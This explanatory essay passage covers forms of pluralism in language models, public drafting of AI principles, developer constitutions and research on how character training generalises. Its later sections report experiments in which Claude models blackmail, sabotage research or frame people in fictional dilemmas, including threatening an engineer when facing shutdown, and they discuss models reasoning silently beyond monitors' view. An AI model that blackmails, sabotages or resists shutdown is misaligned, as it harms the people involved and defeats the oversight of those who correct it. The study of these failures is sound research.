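- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
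- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully answering from a given perspective, such as that of a culture, a philosophy or a political party.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. For a question x, an answer y and a population G, the condition is P_model(y|x) = P_G(y|x).

Suppose someone asks whether doctors should be allowed to help patients die. In an imaginary country, 55% of people would allow it for terminally ill patients who ask, 35% would ban it, 8% would allow it for any adult who asks, and 2% would let doctors end a patient's life without consent.

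| Form of pluralism | What the model answers |
|---|---|
| Overton | Each time, it explains the first three views and leaves out the fourth as unreasonable |
| Steerable | It argues for a ban if the user asks for a traditional Catholic view, and for wide access if the user asks for a libertarian one |
| Distributional | In 100 conversations, it supports the four views about 55, 35, 8 and 2 times |

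A model that gives balanced answers does not match the population, because people rarely answer a poll with an essay on every view. If a balanced essay is counted as a separate response and nobody in the population gives it, a model that always gives it has a total variation distance of 1 from the population, the largest possible. Matching the population would also mean telling one user in 50 that doctors may kill patients without consent. To avoid this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, but then it no longer matches the population exactly.

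Steering conflicts with both other approaches. A user who requests a speech in favour of a ban doesn't want it to present three views. If most users ask for answers that reflect their own opinions, the model's answers will match its users' opinions rather than the country's, and, as with sycophancy, those users will seldom hear the other side.

Steering also requires a default for users who don't specify a perspective, and the definition doesn't provide one. One sensible default would be to explain the reasonable views, state how many people hold each, and argue for one only on request. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each view to avoid false balance. Larger models should be better at stating this support, since they tend to estimate the spread of opinions more accurately. But the developer would still have to decide which views are reasonable and whose opinions to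 report.

Of the three, Overton pluralism fits current assistants best. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the argument that it suits the usual training because long answers typically mention a few perspectives already. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined several community-specific models and used another to summarise their answers. Distributional pluralism fits worst. Sorensen and colleagues found that the post-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model matched US survey answers less closely than the base model did, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.52 compared with 0.36.

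Some decisions still require one answer for everybody, and then the method of combining people's judgments matters. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. If person i out of n gives an answer a positive score jᵢ, its total value is

w_α = [(1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, this formula is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 it is the geometric mean. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest one matters. Suppose seven people give answer A a score of 10 and three give it 1, while all ten give answer B a score of 6. A wins on the ordinary average (7.3 to 6), but B wins on the geometric mean (6 to 5) and on the lowest score (6 to 1). The scores never change, so the winner depends on how much extra weight the developer gives to the people who would be worst off.

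### Asking the public to write principles

Huang and colleagues, from the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, let members of the public write the principles for a model. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive entries.

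To keep one large bloc from deciding everything, the researchers sorted participants into groups that voted alike. This produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the product of the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The lowest-scoring statement in the final list scored 0.723. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 88% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes, despite having less support overall.

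This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a group. A principle that 10% of each group opposes still scores 0.81 and passes, however badly it affects the people who oppose it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, although it considers written principles more open to public debate than the choices of crowd workers.

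The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and the other with Anthropic's. The lists shared about half their ideas. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

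The public's model was also less representative of Americans' political opinions. On OpinionQA, its scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because the principles called for impartiality. It was more willing than the other model to answer factual questions, such as whether the Moon landing was fake.

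People don't necessarily want an assistant that shares their political views, so a model that follows the public's wishes about how it should behave may match the public's opinions less well. Convergence toward poll results could therefore make a model less like the one the public wants, which is a serious problem for the argument from scale.

But the experiment has limits. Participants mostly agreed, but they were voting on general statements, for example that an AI should be respectful, and the selection rule removed the statements that most divided the groups. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles and had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles.

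In an OpenAI study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

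Not all of the 80% figure reflects agreement with the Model Spec, because the reasoning model had previously trained on data about human preferences and might have predicted many of the rankings without the document. Comparing its rankings with and without the document would show how much difference the written principles made.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others after internal review. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. Public input influenced the changes but was only advisory. Leaving the final decision to the company may be justified when a preference creates risks that individual participants had no reason to consider, such as mass political manipulation.

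In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that citizens repeatedly draft, test and revise the principles for national AI models. They argue that a country that doesn't write its own principles may end up with the norms of the leading AI companies. In their computer simulation, the process held up when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the participants in the deliberating body had good intentions. Meeting that condition may be the hardest part in practice.

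### What developers write down

The leading companies don't rely on scale to give their models values. Anthropic's main document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and plays a central role in training. Several Claude models are listed as contributors, so the output of earlier models has helped to shape the values of later ones.

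As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, the constitution also gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say. Businesses that build products with Claude come next, followed by users.

OpenAI has a similar order, which it calls the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), nobody outside the company can override its hard rules, which mainly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the chain itself. Users and developers can change most defaults, such as tone or point of view. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company that trained that judgment would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

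OpenAI also accepts that a sufficiently intelligent model could work out the right behaviour for itself in subjects with objective answers, such as mathematics, but says that intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. A model might be able to state every argument about assisted dying and predict every group's answer, and still have no instruction about which answer to give. Written principles also give people something specific to criticise, which would be hard to find if the model derived all its behaviour from an instruction to be "helpful and safe".

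A document like OpenAI's Model Spec describes only what a developer wants. OpenAI lists several reasons its models don't fully follow it: training can lag behind the document, contradict it, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. In the last case, the model may behave differently when the situation changes.

### How far character training spreads

Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They used three fictional dilemmas in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such behaviour after they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples.

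| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing them with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of correct behaviour alone taught the model surprisingly little. Examples that also included the reasons worked much better. Training on advice to users worked about as well as training on the largest set of direct examples, and it took 28 times less text. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

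Training on the advice also improved behaviour in a broader audit, although the advice never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Training directly on the test situations was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained that way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, the researchers taught models about the constitution before the usual fine-tuning, using documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text. These documents, together with stories about AIs that behave well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, so they had not merely memorised it. But reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving scores on open-ended questions about alignment.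 Models also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

These results support Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that models fall back on pretraining where safety training has gaps, because the stories improved behaviour even though the safety examples stayed the same. The researchers also argue that reinforcement learning didn't cause the original problem, since behaviour kept improving during it. That evidence is weaker because the experiment used tasks meant to make models harmless. Training on other tasks, such as programming, could still have contributed to the problem.

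Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) also cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a narrow range of contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' more encouraging results show that good generalisation is possible with the right data, but they don't show that it is normal.

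### When the text governs the rest

Even a small gap in training can account for most of a model's bad behaviour. Suppose character training covers 99% of the situations a model meets, and the model misbehaves in 0.1% of those and in 20% of the others. It then misbehaves in 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3% of all situations, and about two thirds of that misbehaviour comes from the 1% that training didn't cover. Tests that resemble the training examples would show a rate of only 0.1%.

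In those remaining situations, the writers of the training text regain their influence, but the model follows whatever the text makes likely in that context rather than averaging their opinions. That may be common decency in an ordinary conversation about honesty, or the plot of a thriller when an AI faces shutdown. People who write little online would again have little influence, and so would anyone whose views changed after the text was written.

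Developers can change this fallback by adding text, as Kutasov and colleagues did. They didn't need to anticipate every dilemma, since their stories weren't specifically about blackmail. But Claude models wrote the documents and stories to fit Anthropic's constitution. The more a company uses such material to fill the gaps, the more the values in those gaps come from the company and its earlier models rather than from the original human authors.

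Greater scale could weaken or strengthen the influence of the pretraining text. A larger model may learn the principles behind its character training better and apply them in more situations, so that less of its behaviour depends on the pretraining text. Or it may distinguish more precisely between its character training examples and new situations, and follow the pretraining text more faithfully in the new ones. Kutasov and colleagues improved several generations of Claude with their methods, but they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about scale.

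Gaps may also become harder to find as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the blackmail test, researchers could read why the model chose to threaten Kyle. If a future model reasons silently, researchers may see only the threat. They would then need to examine the model's internal activity to find out whether it misunderstood a principle, followed a story or pursued a goal it learned from rewards.
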